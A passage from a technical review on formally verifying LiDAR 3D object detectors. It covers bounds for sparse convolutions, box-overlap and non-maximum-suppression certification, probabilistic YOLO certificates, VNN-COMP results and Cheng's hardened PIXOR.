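where k runs over the positions in the window, x is zero at inactive cells, and aⱼ is 1 if the output cell is active and 0 if it is not. The weights Wₖ and the constant b already include batch normalization. Graham and van der Maaten apply normalization and ReLU only to active cells, so an inactive cell stays at zero. A dense convolution would put ReLU(b) there if its whole window were empty.

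### When the active cells are known

If every aⱼ is fixed, this layer is easy to bound. The survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes sparse convolution as a form of masked convolution, and a constant mask is a multiplication by zeros and ones. In software, a list that *Spira* (Adamopoulos, Poulopoulou and colleagues, 2025) calls a kernel map records which input cell contributes to which output cell, and with which weight. Fixed active cells give a fixed list, which amounts to one large matrix that is mostly zeros, so the interval and linear bounds for affine layers apply without any new relaxation. With 64 channels and windows of 3 × 3 × 3 cells, each output depends on at most 27 × 64 = 1,728 inputs.

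A literature search found no verifier that supports sparse convolution. If the active cells are fixed, an engineer can work around this by rewriting each layer as a matrix, or as a dense convolution followed by a mask.

Fixed active cells are also enough when a car moves as a whole along one direction. As with pillars, the border crossings divide the range of shifts into a few dozen intervals. No cell becomes active or inactive within an interval, so each interval has a single known mask.

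### An on/off variable for each cell

When points move independently, the verifier must handle cells that may or may not be active. Ignoring the caps, an input voxel is certain to be active if it holds at least one must-point, and uncertain if only may-points can reach it. Uncertain voxels include empty ones that a point could move into. With points spread evenly and ε = 1 cm, 23% of the SECOND voxels that hold a single point are uncertain, but only about 1% of those that hold three. Uncertain cells should therefore be rare on nearby cars and common on distant ones, where many voxels hold one point. At ε = 5 cm, even a voxel with five points has no must-point 35% of the time.

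Let zⱼ be the value that a dense layer would compute at cell j after ReLU, and suppose it lies between l and u. The sparse layer's output yⱼ lies in [l, u] if the cell is certain to be active, lies in [0, u] if it may or may not be active, and is zero if it is certain to be inactive. These bounds are sound but can be very loose.

In a row of five cells, cells 1, 2 and 4 hold the value 1, and the others are empty. A submanifold layer has the kernel (0.5, 1, 0.5) and the constant −0.2. Cell 2 contains a single point, which may move to cell 3 and take the value 1 with it. If the point stays, the output at cell 2 is 0.5 · 1 + 1 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 − 0.2 = 1.3, and cell 3 is inactive. The sums at all active cells are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them.

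| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in cell 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Point in cell 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Interval bounds | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0 to 1.8 | 0 to 1.8 | 0.8 to 1.3 |

The upper limit of 1.8 would require the point to be in both cells at once. The outputs at cells 2 and 3 always add up to 1.3, but the intervals allow any sum from 0 to 3.6.

A mixed-integer solver, which handles yes-or-no variables together with ordinary numbers, can represent the layer exactly. For each uncertain cell it needs four inequalities:

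l·a ≤ y ≤ u·a  and  z − u(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the right-hand pair forces y = z, and if a = 0, the left-hand pair forces y = 0. In the example, the condition a₂ + a₃ = 1 means that the point is in exactly one of the two cells. In general, let pᵢⱼ be 1 if point i lies in cell j and 0 otherwise. Then aⱼ ≥ pᵢⱼ for every point i, and aⱼ ≤ Σᵢ pᵢⱼ.

Much of the benefit remains even before the solver splits into cases, when a₂ can take any value t between 0 and 1. The inputs at cells 2 and 3 are then t and 1 − t, so z₂ = 0.8 + 0.5t and z₃ = 1.3 − 0.5t, both between 0.8 and 1.3. With these limits, the inequalities confine the sum of the two outputs to between 0.8 and 1.3, a range 0.5 wide instead of 3.6.

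Splitting should also be more effective here than in an ordinary network, where fixing the sign of one neuron settles only that neuron. Fixing the position of one point settles its contribution to the activity of every cell it can reach, in all channels and in every submanifold layer of the phase. These layers share one mask, so the number of possible masks does not grow with depth. Branch-and-bound must still handle the usual uncertain ReLUs.

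### How the uncertainty spreads

An ordinary sparse convolution often removes uncertainty about which cells are active. An output cell is uncertain only if its window contains at least one cell that may be active but none that is certain to be. Suppose the next layer in the example is an ordinary sparse convolution with the same kernel and constant, and a stride of two. Its first window covers cells 1 to 3 and its second covers cells 3 to 5. Cells 1 and 4 are certain to be active, so both outputs are too.

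Their values are still uncertain. The first output is 1.75 if the point stays in cell 2 and 0.85 if it moves, but the interval bounds are 0.2 and 3.15, more than three times as far apart as the two possible values. After two layers, most of the looseness arises because the intervals don't record that a single point caused all the changes.

The size and overlap of the windows also affect how many cells become uncertain. Graham, Engelcke and van der Maaten halve the resolution with windows two cells wide that do not overlap. Each input cell then belongs to one window, so the number of uncertain cells cannot grow. With overlapping windows of 3 × 3 × 3 cells and no reduction in resolution, one uncertain cell on the edge of a thinly covered object can make up to 27 output cells uncertain.

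Submanifold layers keep the mask fixed but spread the uncertain values by one cell in each direction per layer. After three such layers, a single uncertain voxel can influence every active cell in a 7 × 7 × 7 block.

For a car that shifts and turns at once, bounding a whole range of movements may be preferable to finding every crossing. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) does something similar for camera images, marking every pixel that a known object, such as a runway marking, could cover over a range of camera positions and angles. The same idea would give the voxels that a car may occupy, but a proof about a detector also needs the voxels that the car is certain to occupy, because the lower limits depend on them.

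### What transfers from graph networks

A graph network has much the same structure, with nodes corresponding to voxels and connections to pairs of voxels that share a window. In *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2024) bound such networks when some connections may be missing. They let the weight of each uncertain connection take any value from 0 (missing) to 1 (present), and carry the weights through the network as variables in polynomials. In the example with five cells, the sum of outputs 2 and 3 would become 1.3 − t + t², which lies between 1.05 and 1.3. This range is half as wide as the one from the linear inequalities.

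They tested networks with three rounds of exchange between neighbors and 64 neurons per node. On protein graphs with 4 to 238 nodes, they verified almost all cases with feature changes of up to 0.001. They verified noticeably fewer on enzyme graphs with 11 to 66 nodes. Checking every possible graph separately quickly became too slow, while their method stayed fast.

The complexity is polynomial in the number of uncertain connections, but the exponent is three times the number of rounds. With 70 uncertain connections and three rounds, the worst case is on the order of 70⁹, or 4 × 10¹⁶, polynomial terms. The factor of three comes from a normalization step, in which the network scales each message by the number of neighbors at both ends. Sparse convolution has no such step and multiplies by only one uncertain mask per layer, so the exponent should drop to one per layer, giving 70³ = 343,000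 terms after three layers. That is still a lot to store for every value, and merging terms to save space loosens the bounds.

Some adaptation would be necessary. A graph convolution uses the same weights for all neighbors, whereas a sparse convolution has separate weights for each position in the window. This difference is easy to handle because the weights are constants. Handling voxel activity requires a bigger change. When a voxel becomes inactive, all its connections disappear together and its output becomes zero, so the connections and the output must all share one variable. Treating them as independent would be sound but would again allow impossible combinations.

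Liu and colleagues use an exact solver that treats each uncertain message as either zero or its value. They first encode only the last layer, using precomputed bounds for that layer's inputs. If that does not prove the property, they add the layer before it, and so on. A verifier for SECOND could likewise start with the dense layers and add the sparse ones only when necessary.

Search with bounds that are quick to compute may work even better than a general solver. In *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, a search of this kind solved all 2,708 tasks on a citation network with up to ten changed connections, in 0.04 seconds on average. The solver by Liu and colleagues finished 1,656 of them, and the one from *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* finished 1,937. These networks sum over neighbors,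 and the test used a weaker form of the robustness property. Ten is also a small number of changes compared with the 70 or so undecided points on one car, all of which can move at once.

Recent work on fixed graphs is relevant once the mask is known. In *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026) keep the connections fixed and let the features of nodes and connections vary. Their networks add a connection's features to a message, which cannot switch the message off, so this does not model an uncertain voxel. At a feature change of 0.005, they verified 45 of 81 enzyme graphs, taking 8 seconds per graph. The software that Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff built on verified 37, taking 0.16 seconds per graph.

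The problem with that comparison is that the paper describes an input set in which a single variable shifts a given feature at all nodes together, although the stated property lets each node change independently. If the code does the same, the proofs cover far fewer inputs than the property requires. The equivalent for point clouds would be requiring every point to move by the same amount.

Tumlin and colleagues also save time by verifying one node's output using only the nodes around it. For a three-layer network on a power grid with 118 nodes, each check typically needed only 15 to 35 of them. The same method applies directly to the sparse layers of a detector, where each output depends on a limited block of voxels. Outputs of the dense layers that follow depend on a much larger area, so the saving for a complete detector would be smaller.

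### Attackers who change only a few cells

An attacker who can add or remove k points changes at most k voxels, provided the caps do not apply. Moving k points changes at most 2k voxels. In related research on images, an attacker may change a few pixels arbitrarily but must leave the rest alone. Researchers call this an ℓ₀ perturbation, after the count of changed entries.

Ordinary interval bounds don't help here, because any pixel may change, so the intervals cover every possible image. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) gives an exact rule for the minimum of a linear function when t pixels may change. The rule computes how far each pixel could lower the result and subtracts only the t largest drops. In the paper's example, the function 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ starts at 3.95, and its three inputs can lower it by 1.4, 3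 and 11.55. If two inputs may change, the minimum is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. If all three may change, it is −12.

The rule also works for pixels with several channels, after adding the channels' drops together. A voxel with 64 features fits this form, and its activity aⱼ could be one more channel. The verifier would then bound the product of activity and convolution with the same kind of inequalities as before. Like pixel values, a voxel's features have a natural range, because every point must lie inside the voxel.

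The rule proves little on its own. When one pixel could change, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen verified 94 of 97 robust images for one network trained on handwritten digits, but none for their largest digit network or for any network trained on clothing or color photographs. The remaining looseness in the bounds comes from the ReLUs. The rule is more useful inside CoVerD, an existing complete verifier, where it cut the running time on the hardest tests by a factor of 1.24 to 7.07. CoVerD checks overlapping groups of pixels chosen so that every possible set of t pixels lies in at least one group.

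Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, go further by splitting on where the changes are. Each case specifies a set of pixels and a minimum number of changes that fall inside it if the attacker uses the whole budget. If the bound for a case fails, the verifier either fixes the location of another changed pixel or divides the set into smaller overlapping ones. They tested 13 networks with 384 to 34,688 neurons and left out images for which an attack was already known:

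| Changed pixels | Cases tested | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 |

With the rule from Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, CoVerD verified 375 of the 740 cases with five changed pixels. Deng and colleagues tried only three changed pixels on the network with 34,688 neurons. The eight cases they verified took an average of 13 minutes each on a server with four large GPUs.

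For a LiDAR detector, the size of the network is a bigger problem than the number of combinations. A single sparse layer with 64 channels and 6,000 active voxels has 384,000 neurons, 11 times as many as the largest network in these tests. There are about 10¹² ways to choose two of SECOND's 1.4 million voxels, fewer than the 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five pixels from a digit image. Few-cell verification also doesn't help when every point may move by 1 cm, because nearly all occupied voxels then change a little.

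### Removing the jump

Even with smooth assignment, a sparse network's output can jump when a cell becomes active. Suppose the point in cell 2 of the example has just begun to contribute to cell 3, with a weight close to zero. If this makes cell 3 active in the submanifold layer, the output at cell 3 jumps from 0 to 0.5 · 1 + 0 + 0.5 · 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

A designer could replace aⱼ with a factor that rises continuously, such as min(1, w/0.1), where w is the total weight of the points in the cell. At w = 0.01 the output would then be about 0.08. The factor still rises steeply, so bounds would be tight only for small movements.

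In ordinary sparse convolution, the only jump of this kind is from 0 to ReLU(b), when the first cell in an empty window becomes active. The remedy is simpler here. If training keeps b at or below zero in every channel, ReLU(b) is zero and the layer computes exactly what a dense convolution would. Older sparse networks avoided the jump by giving every inactive cell the value that a dense convolution would produce in an empty region. Graham and van der Maaten dropped this step to simplify the computation.

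Their tests on handwritten Chinese characters suggest the type of convolution makes little difference to accuracy. One network had an error rate of 4.15% with dense convolutions, 4.11% with ordinary sparse ones and 4.67% with submanifold ones, and needed 41, 25 and 7.4 million operations respectively. Replacing the submanifold layers would therefore give up most of the savings. In 3D the active region grows faster than in these flat images, so the extra computation for a detector like SECOND would probably be greater.

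## Bounding every stage: anchors, box overlap and non-maximum suppression

After a verifier propagates bounds through voxelization and every convolution, it has a lower and an upper limit for each raw output. It must still prove that a good box reaches the final list.

That proof does not need to cover the matching of anchors to labeled objects, which happens only during training. Software measures how much each anchor overlaps the labeled objects and uses the result to decide what the network should output at that anchor. This step has its own thresholds and jumps, but at run time there are no labels and the anchors are constants. The proof must still convert offsets into boxes, determine which boxes can outscore which, and follow NMS through every possible ranking.

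### From offsets to boxes

Decoding is easy to bound because each position and size depends on one network output and always rises with it, so the limits of the output give the exact limits of the decoded value. If PointPillars' Δx for a car anchor lies between −0.047 and 0.047, the center of the box lies within 20 cm of the anchor's center along the x-axis. If the length output lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the box is between 3.71 and 4.10 m long. The function that converts a raw score to a value between 0 and 1 also always rises, so a verifier can compare raw scores directly. If the prediction of which end is the front flips, the box turns by 180° and its outline stays the same.

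The overlap with the true box is harder to bound because it depends on all these values through products and a division. In *Verification for Object Detection*, an early version of *VerifIoU*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) describe two methods for axis-aligned boxes. Both start from a fixed true box and an interval for each of the four sides of the predicted box.

Their baseline applies interval arithmetic to each operation in the IoU formula. Seen from above, take a true box of 3.9 × 1.6 m and a predicted box that matches it, except that each side may be off by up to 10 cm. The predicted area lies between 3.7 · 1.4 = 5.18 m² and 4.1 · 1.8 = 7.38 m², and the shared area lies between 5.18 and 6.24 m². The lower bound on the IoU is therefore

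5.18 / (6.24 + 7.38 − 5.18) = 0.61.

This would require the predicted box to be as small as possible in one part of the formula and as large as possible in another. The resulting upper bound is 1.20, although IoU cannot exceed 1.

The better method, called IBP IoU, relies on how the IoU changes as the sides of an axis-aligned box move. Moving one side toward the matching side of the true box raises the IoU, and moving it past that side lowers it, wherever the other three sides are. The IoU is therefore highest when every side is as close to its target as its interval allows. The lowest IoU occurs with every side at one end of its interval, so there are at most 16 boxes to compare. In the example, the worst of these is the smallest box, with an IoU of 0.83. At a threshold of 0.7, this method proves the property but the baseline does not.

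Cohen and colleagues tested small networks that find a handwritten digit or a runway and return only four coordinates, so they had no anchors or ranking. Raviv, Elboher and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Object Detection*, used the same networks but wrote the IoU test as extra network layers for an existing verifier. They avoided division by checking whether the shared area minus τ times the combined area is positive. With noise of 0.0001 they proved that the boxes stayed in place, and with noise of 0.01 they found counterexamples. They also ran the verifier on an unmodified YOLOv5 with 64 × 48 pixel images, where every attempt ended in a counterexample or a timeout.

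### IoUCert's change of coordinates

An anchor-based network outputs a box's center and size, and converting these into four separate intervals for the sides loses information. Suppose the size of the predicted box is certain and its center may be off by 20 cm in each direction. Each side can then move by 20 cm, so treating the intervals as independent also allows the box to shrink to 3.5 × 1.2 m, with an IoU of 0.67. The real box can only shift, and its IoU never falls below 0.71.

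Brückner and colleagues avoid this loss in IoUCert. Let z₀ and z₂ be the rear and front sides of the box. Their sum is twice the center x, and their difference is the length l, so the limits on the network's outputs become

2x_min ≤ z₀ + z₂ ≤ 2x_max  and  l_min ≤ z₂ − z₀ ≤ l_max.

Plotted with z₀ and z₂ as axes, these limits form a rectangle turned by 45°. IBP IoU would use the larger upright rectangle around it. Brückner and colleagues prove that the highest and lowest IoU occur at points from a list of 13: the 4 corners of the turned rectangle, 8 points where the lines along its edges meet the lines on which a predicted side coincides with a true side, and the point where both sides coincide. The two sides across the car give another 13 points, so there are 13 × 13 = 169 combinations. The software discards those that break the limits and computes the IoU of the rest.

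These bounds are as tight as possible given a separate interval for each offset. But if the network always shifts a box forward when it lengthens it, the separate intervals have already discarded that relationship.

IoUCert treats a box as a candidate for the top score if its highest possible score is at least as high as the best guaranteed score of any box. For instance, if two boxes have score ranges of 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.7 to 0.8, either could come first. Verification requires every candidate to have the right class and enough overlap, and at least one box to be certain to score above the threshold. If the bounds are too loose to show this, the verifier splits uncertain neurons and tries again.

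Checking only the highest-scoring box is enough for a scene with one object, because NMS never removes that box. In a street scene, the highest-scoring box may belong to another car, so checking it does not show whether the car in question is detected. Brückner and colleagues leave scenes with multiple objects, and how those objects interact in NMS, to future work.

### What IoUCert verified

They tested three kinds of image detector, each on 50 images that it handled correctly. SSD (11.3 million parameters) and two versions of YOLOv3-tiny (8.7 million each) detected runways, and a reduced YOLOv2 detected everyday objects. The table gives the share of images verified and the average time per image, including images where verification failed.

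| Detector | Brightness, 0.1 | Brightness, 0.3 | Contrast, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, 128 × 128 pixels | 80%, 731 s | 18%, 458 s | 60%, 886 s |
| YOLOv2, reduced | 94%, 24 s | 56%, 39 s | 96%, 33 s |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 64 × 64 | 100%, 20 s | 100%, 56 s | 100%, 39 s |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 128 × 128 | 100%, 191 s | 84%, 381 s | 86%, 350 s |

None of the unverified cases in the table timed out; in each, the verifier established that the detector was not robust. For motion blur at full strength along one direction, it verified 45 of 50 images with the smaller YOLOv3 and 49 with the larger.

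These are strong results for networks of this size, but the perturbations are easy to verify. A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, so a single number describes each perturbation. The LiDAR equivalent is a car that shifts along one line. Verifying a detector when points move independently would be far harder.

The new IoU bounds were more than 50% tighter than those of IBP IoU, but the total time on SSD ranged from 4.8% longer to 5.4% shorter. The tighter bounds reduced splitting somewhat but took longer to compute.

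Replacing max-pooling with average pooling made a much larger difference. For the smaller YOLOv3 at a brightness change of 0.3, Brückner and colleagues verified all 50 images with average pooling, in 56 seconds each. With max-pooling they verified 15, and 33 reached the half-hour limit. Average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell only from 86.9% to 86.6% with average pooling. PointPillars would gain little from this replacement, because its backbone lowers the resolution with convolutions and its only max-pooling is inside the pillars.

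### Why a rotated box needs a different bound

LiDAR boxes also have a heading, which breaks both derivations. For a box with center (x, y), length l, width w and heading θ, the corners seen from above are at

(x + s·(l/2) cos θ − t·(w/2) sin θ,  y + s·(l/2) sin θ + t·(w/2) cos θ)

where s and t are each 1 or −1. Length, width and heading all move every corner. The area shared with the true box is no longer a product of two overlaps, one along each axis. It is a polygon with up to eight sides, and its shape changes as edges cross. Whether a longer box fits better now depends on its heading and width, so a verifier can't treat the sides one at a time. The 169 points don't help either, because they rely on sides that line up with those of the true box. Only the height stays simple, since the boxes turn about a vertical axis.

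A replacement that needs little computation is to find an axis-aligned rectangle that fits inside the predicted box at every possible heading. For a car box with the right size and position but a heading error of up to 5° either way, the largest such rectangle is about 3.80 × 1.27 m, which guarantees an IoU of at least 0.63. The true minimum is 0.89, and the IoU would fall to 0.70 only if the heading were off by 17°. A better method would split the range of headings into small pieces, shrink the box slightly in each, and compute the overlap of two fixed shapes. *COMMIT* has an overlap bound for rotated boxes, but uses it with randomized smoothing.

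PointPillars ignores rotation in NMS, so axis-aligned overlaps are enough for that step. But NMS compares two predicted boxes, both uncertain, while IBP IoU and IoUCert assume that one box is fixed.

### How one score can remove two cars

Two parked cars, each 3.9 m long, stand in line with a gap of 20 cm. Measured from the rear of the first, car 1 extends from 0 to 3.9 m and car 2 from 4.1 to 8 m. The network returns three boxes of the correct width:

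| Box | Extent | Score | IoU with car 1 | IoU with car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 4.8 m | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| B | 0 to 8 m | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| C | 3.2 to 8 m | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Boxes A and B overlap with an IoU of 0.6, as do B and C, while A and C overlap by only 0.2. With an NMS threshold of 0.5, the software keeps A and deletes B. C then does not overlap strongly with any remaining box, so it stays, and the detector reports both cars.

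If the score of B rises by 0.06 to 0.91 while A and C stay the same, the software keeps B first and deletes both A and C. The output is a single box 8 m long. Its IoU with each car is 0.49, so both cars have disappeared by the definition used here, although a planner would still treat the space as occupied.

The YOLO task in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* would miss this failure because it checks only raw boxes, and A is still a good raw box for car 1 when NMS deletes it.

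To rule the failure out, a verifier has to show that B cannot overtake A. If each score may vary by 0.02, A stays at or above 0.88 and B at or below 0.87, so the order is certain, but a variation of 0.03 is enough to make it uncertain. Before the squeezing function the two scores are 2.20 and 1.73, so the bounds can extend at most about 0.23 on either side of each raw score, which is hard to achieve after more than a dozen layers.

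Detecting car 2 depends on a longer chain. C survives only because A removes B, so the detection depends on the score of a box around a different car. In a row of parked cars, such chains could run through several vehicles.

### A condition that allows for reordering

Most changes of rank are harmless. When two near-copies of a good box swap places, the detector reports the other one and the car is still there. Liu and colleagues, in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, build on this observation. Let Z be a region that contains the possible raw outputs, η the NMS threshold and b* the true box. A predicted box i belongs to their safe set if two conditions hold for every output in Z:

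1. Box i has the right class, a score above the detector's minimum and an IoU of at least τ with b*.
2. No box of the same class that scores at least as high as i and overlaps it by at least η has an IoU below τ with b*.

If the safe set contains a box i, the object cannot disappear from the final output. Either i is in the final output, or some box in the final output removed it. That box must have scored at least as high as i and overlapped it by at least η, so by the second condition it is a good box for the object.

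The condition is sound but stricter than necessary. For car 1, it holds as long as B's score cannot reach A's. For car 2, it fails even if nothing changes, because B outscores C, overlaps it by 0.6 and fits car 2 badly. The condition ignores the fact that A has already removed B.

An exact test would give each box a binary variable that equals 1 when no surviving box of the same class both outscores it and overlaps it too much. Twenty nearby boxes form 190 pairs, but only pairs with an uncertain score order or overlap would need extra variables. In the example, scores vary by 0.02, so every comparison that matters is certain and the proof for car 2 is immediate. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Brückner and colleagues attempt such a test.

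Liu and colleagues check the safe set with a mixed-integer solver. Each raw output is a variable with a lower and an upper limit. The sides of the boxes follow from their centers and sizes, binary variables encode each minimum and maximum, and areas are products of two variables. To avoid the division in the IoU, the solver takes a trial value t and minimizes the intersection area minus t times the union area. If the minimum is not negative, the IoU is always at least t. Bisection narrows t to within 0.00001 in 17 rounds. Because the software first discards boxes that cannot interfere, this step takes an average of 4.9 seconds per object.

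As printed, the pseudocode in the paper's appendix compares each box that certainly has the right class only with boxes whose class is uncertain. A and B are both certainly cars, so it would never compare them and would declare car 1 safe even if B could reach 0.91. The written condition does not have this gap, and the software used in the experiments may follow that condition rather than the pseudocode.

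### Output ranges from random samples

Liu and colleagues obtain the region Z by sampling the outputs, because they estimate that ordinary bound propagation through a full-size YOLO, with images of 640 × 640 pixels, could need more than 5,000 GB of memory.

They first run the network on 30,000 randomly changed copies of the image and record how far each output moves from its original value. They then draw 5,000 new copies and multiply all these distances by the smallest factor c that makes every new output fit within them. Z is the resulting box-shaped region around the original output. Since the second round estimates only c, its sample size does not have to grow with the number of outputs. Scenario theory, a branch of statistics, then guarantees with 99% confidence that at least 99% of random changes give outputs inside Z.

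If the solver finds a point y in Z at which the object disappears, the network may never produce y, so Liu and colleagues estimate how far y is from any real output. With 2,000 further samples, they measure the distance from y to the nearest output, B, and to the farthest, A. They remove from Z a ball around y with radius

d = max(0, (B − C(A − B)) / (1 + 2C)).

The correction is needed because, with so many outputs, even a point the network can produce may be far from every sample. The constant C measures this effect and comes from repeating the comparison around 3,000 real outputs. For example, with B = 1, A = 1.2 and C = 2, the radius is 0.12. If d is nearly zero, the object is reported as unsafe. Otherwise, the solver tries again on the smaller region.

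Each such refinement weakens the guarantee, so they allow only one. With 37,000 samples in total per object, they can state with 98% confidence that at most 2% of random changes make the object disappear.

They tested eight YOLO models from four generations on 100 everyday photographs with 527 objects, changing each pixel at random by up to 1/255 or 2/255 of its range. They checked the certificates with a million more random changes per object. With the medium-sized YOLO11 and the smaller noise, 363 objects passed this check, and the method certified about 345 of them. It also certified about five of the 164 that did not pass. Across all models and both noise levels, it certified 85% to 97% of the objects that passed, and 98.6% to 100% of its certificates were for objects that passed.

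### What the 98% guarantee is worth

A much simpler test gives the same guarantee. It runs the complete detector, including NMS, on 194 random changes and checks that the object is found every time. If more than 2% of changes made the object disappear, the chance of 194 successes in a row would be below 0.98¹⁹⁴, which is just under 2%. With 37,000 successful runs, the same reasoning would limit the failure rate to about 0.01%. Liu and colleagues compare their method with a sampling approach that needs over 11 million samples, but that approach bounds the IoU of each of 25,200 boxes separately, while this test only checks whether the object disappears.

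Both guarantees cover only random changes. An attacker can search for the rare change that does the most damage, which a random sample would almost never include. On average, the certified IoU limits differed by 0.39 to 0.53 from the values that a deliberate attack reached. Liu and colleagues treat a smaller difference as a sign of a tighter bound, but the difference is absolute, so it does not show how often the attack went below the certified limit. Similarly, random jitter of 1 cm in LiDAR data would practically never push all 70 undecided points on a car across their pillar borders in the most harmful combination.

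Brückner and colleagues write that a probabilistic verifier produces unsound certificates "even for small models". They cite *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* but give no example. A search found no reply. If "sound" means that a certified object can never disappear, the charge is correct but adds little, since Liu and colleagues themselves say that their guarantee is probabilistic, and the five failed certificates are within what a 2% failure rate allows. The gap in the pseudocode would be a more serious fault, because it affects the one step that is meant to be exact, but Brückner and colleagues do not mention it.

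That step may be the most useful part of the work for LiDAR. The safe-set proof holds for any region Z, so if bound propagation supplied Z, the result would be a deterministic proof covering the steps from the raw outputs to the final list. PointPillars' NMS would fit the solver's format because it ignores rotation, and a separate bound could handle the rotated overlap with the true box. The verifier would still need tight limits on the scores of all the anchors around a car, because one badly fitting anchor with a loose upper limit could empty the safe set.

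### Peaks in CenterPoint's heatmap

The single-stage version of CenterPoint, which reports an object at every heatmap peak, has a milder form of the same problem. The verifier doesn't need to compute overlaps between predicted boxes, and the cells it must compare are fixed in advance.

A detection can still disappear when the value of a neighboring cell changes. Suppose two pedestrians stand close together and the heatmap values along the line between them are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.70, with lower values all around. The first and last cells are peaks. If the middle value rises to 0.65, the first cell is no longer higher than all its neighbors and the detector misses that pedestrian, even though the cell's own value is still 0.60.

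This case also has a simple sufficient condition. Suppose the box read from any cell in a group around the object is certain to be good. If the highest value in the group is above the score threshold and exceeds every neighboring value outside the group, its cell must be a peak, apart from exact ties. For example, if two cells have ranges of 0.70 to 0.78 and 0.74 to 0.80, the highest value is at least 0.74. If outside neighbors never exceed 0.60, the proof succeeds whichever of the two cells has the highest value. The safe set, by contrast, requires one particular box to be good and then rules out its rivals one by one.

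Separate intervals may still be too loose, because a change in the input often raises neighboring cells together. In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) account for this dependence in networks that locate landmarks in camera images, such as points on an airplane. They describe all possible heatmaps as a central heatmap plus a sum of fixed patterns, each multiplied by an unknown between −1 and 1, so one unknown can change many cells at once. A mixed-integer solver then searches this set for a heatmap whose highest cell is too far from the true position. If there is none, the property is proved; otherwise the result is unknown, because the set may contain heatmaps that the network cannot produce.

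Luo and Liu use one heatmap per landmark and find its highest cell, whereas CenterPoint's heatmap for cars has a peak for every car. A verifier could apply the same search to a small window around one car and require a peak inside the window. This would not be enough for CenterPoint's two-stage version, which still uses NMS.

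## Certifying only the network between the feature grid and the raw outputs

In PointPillars, the discontinuous steps all come before or after the network core, which consists of operations that verifiers have handled for years. One proposal is therefore to certify the core alone and to bound or redesign the steps on either side separately.

A certificate for the core can also be reused. Suppose a verifier proves that the network detects the car for every feature grid in some region C. The proof does not depend on how a grid came to be in C, so it covers moved points, added points and a turned car, provided the resulting features stay in C. It also remains valid if someone later finds a tighter bound for the pillars.

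### What verifiers can do with a detector's core

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, which builds on the CROWN bounds and branch-and-bound described earlier, won the yearly contest again. It supports convolutions, pooling, residual connections and sigmoids, among other operations. It proved all 18 properties for VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. The PointPillars backbone has only about 4.8 million weights, assuming four bytes per weight, so the number of weights is probably not the obstacle to certifying it.

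The YOLO task in VNN-COMP, which checks raw boxes without NMS, comes closest to a detector's core. Its network, a reduced YOLOv2 trained on adversarially perturbed images, takes 3 × 52 × 52 = 8,112 numbers and returns 125 × 13 × 13 = 21,125, which describe five boxes for each of 169 grid cells. In 2026 the tools had six hours for 72 instances, an average of five minutes each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports the 2025 results.

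| Tool | Proved in 2025, of 72 | Proved in 2026, of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 61 | 66 |
| NeuralSAT | 52 | 64 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 50 |
| NNV | 71 | no result listed |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 64 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | 8 |

No tool found a counterexample in either year. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic verifier that uses linear bounds with optimized slopes and never splits into cases. It proved 8 instances while α,β-CROWN proved 66, which suggests that most of these instances need branch-and-bound. Vibecheck is a new verifier that its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant.

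I would not read much into NNV's 71.

NNV also includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the 2025 report does not specify which method the tool used on YOLO. Under one of that year's scoring rules, 19 of NNV's answers on an image-classification task counted as wrong.

A LiDAR core takes a much larger input than this YOLO. The feature grid of PointPillars has 64 × 440 × 500, or about 14 million, numbers. A verifier could cover only the area around one car, but even a 20 m square contains 125 × 125 pillars, or a million numbers, over 120 times as many as the YOLO input. Most of these numbers are zeros that cannot change, which should make verification easier.

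### Cheng's hardened PIXOR

The main LiDAR example of this approach is *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020). It starts from PIXOR, a detector that views the scene from above. PIXOR divides space into 0.1 m cells and stores the density of points in each, without a per-point network. For every 0.4 m square on the ground, the network returns seven numbers without using anchors: a score, the cosine and sine of the heading, two offsets to the car's center, and the logarithms of width and length.

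Cheng first defines a critical area, where missing a car is immediately dangerous. In the experiments, this area extends 30 m ahead and 15 m to either side, which covers 75 × 75 of the 200 × 175 output cells. A missed car in this area counts as a safety failure, but a false alarm does not.

The method then takes an ordinarily trained PIXOR, freezes its backbone, and duplicates its last few layers, called the header. One copy keeps its weights and handles everything outside the critical area. Cheng retrains the other copy for the critical area, using a loss that allows for tolerances. At a cell with a labeled car, this loss is zero if the score reaches the detection threshold and each of the six box values lies within a tolerance δ of its label. At a cell without a car, the loss is zero if the score stays below the threshold. An ordinary loss is zero only for a perfect prediction, which does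 not occur in practice.

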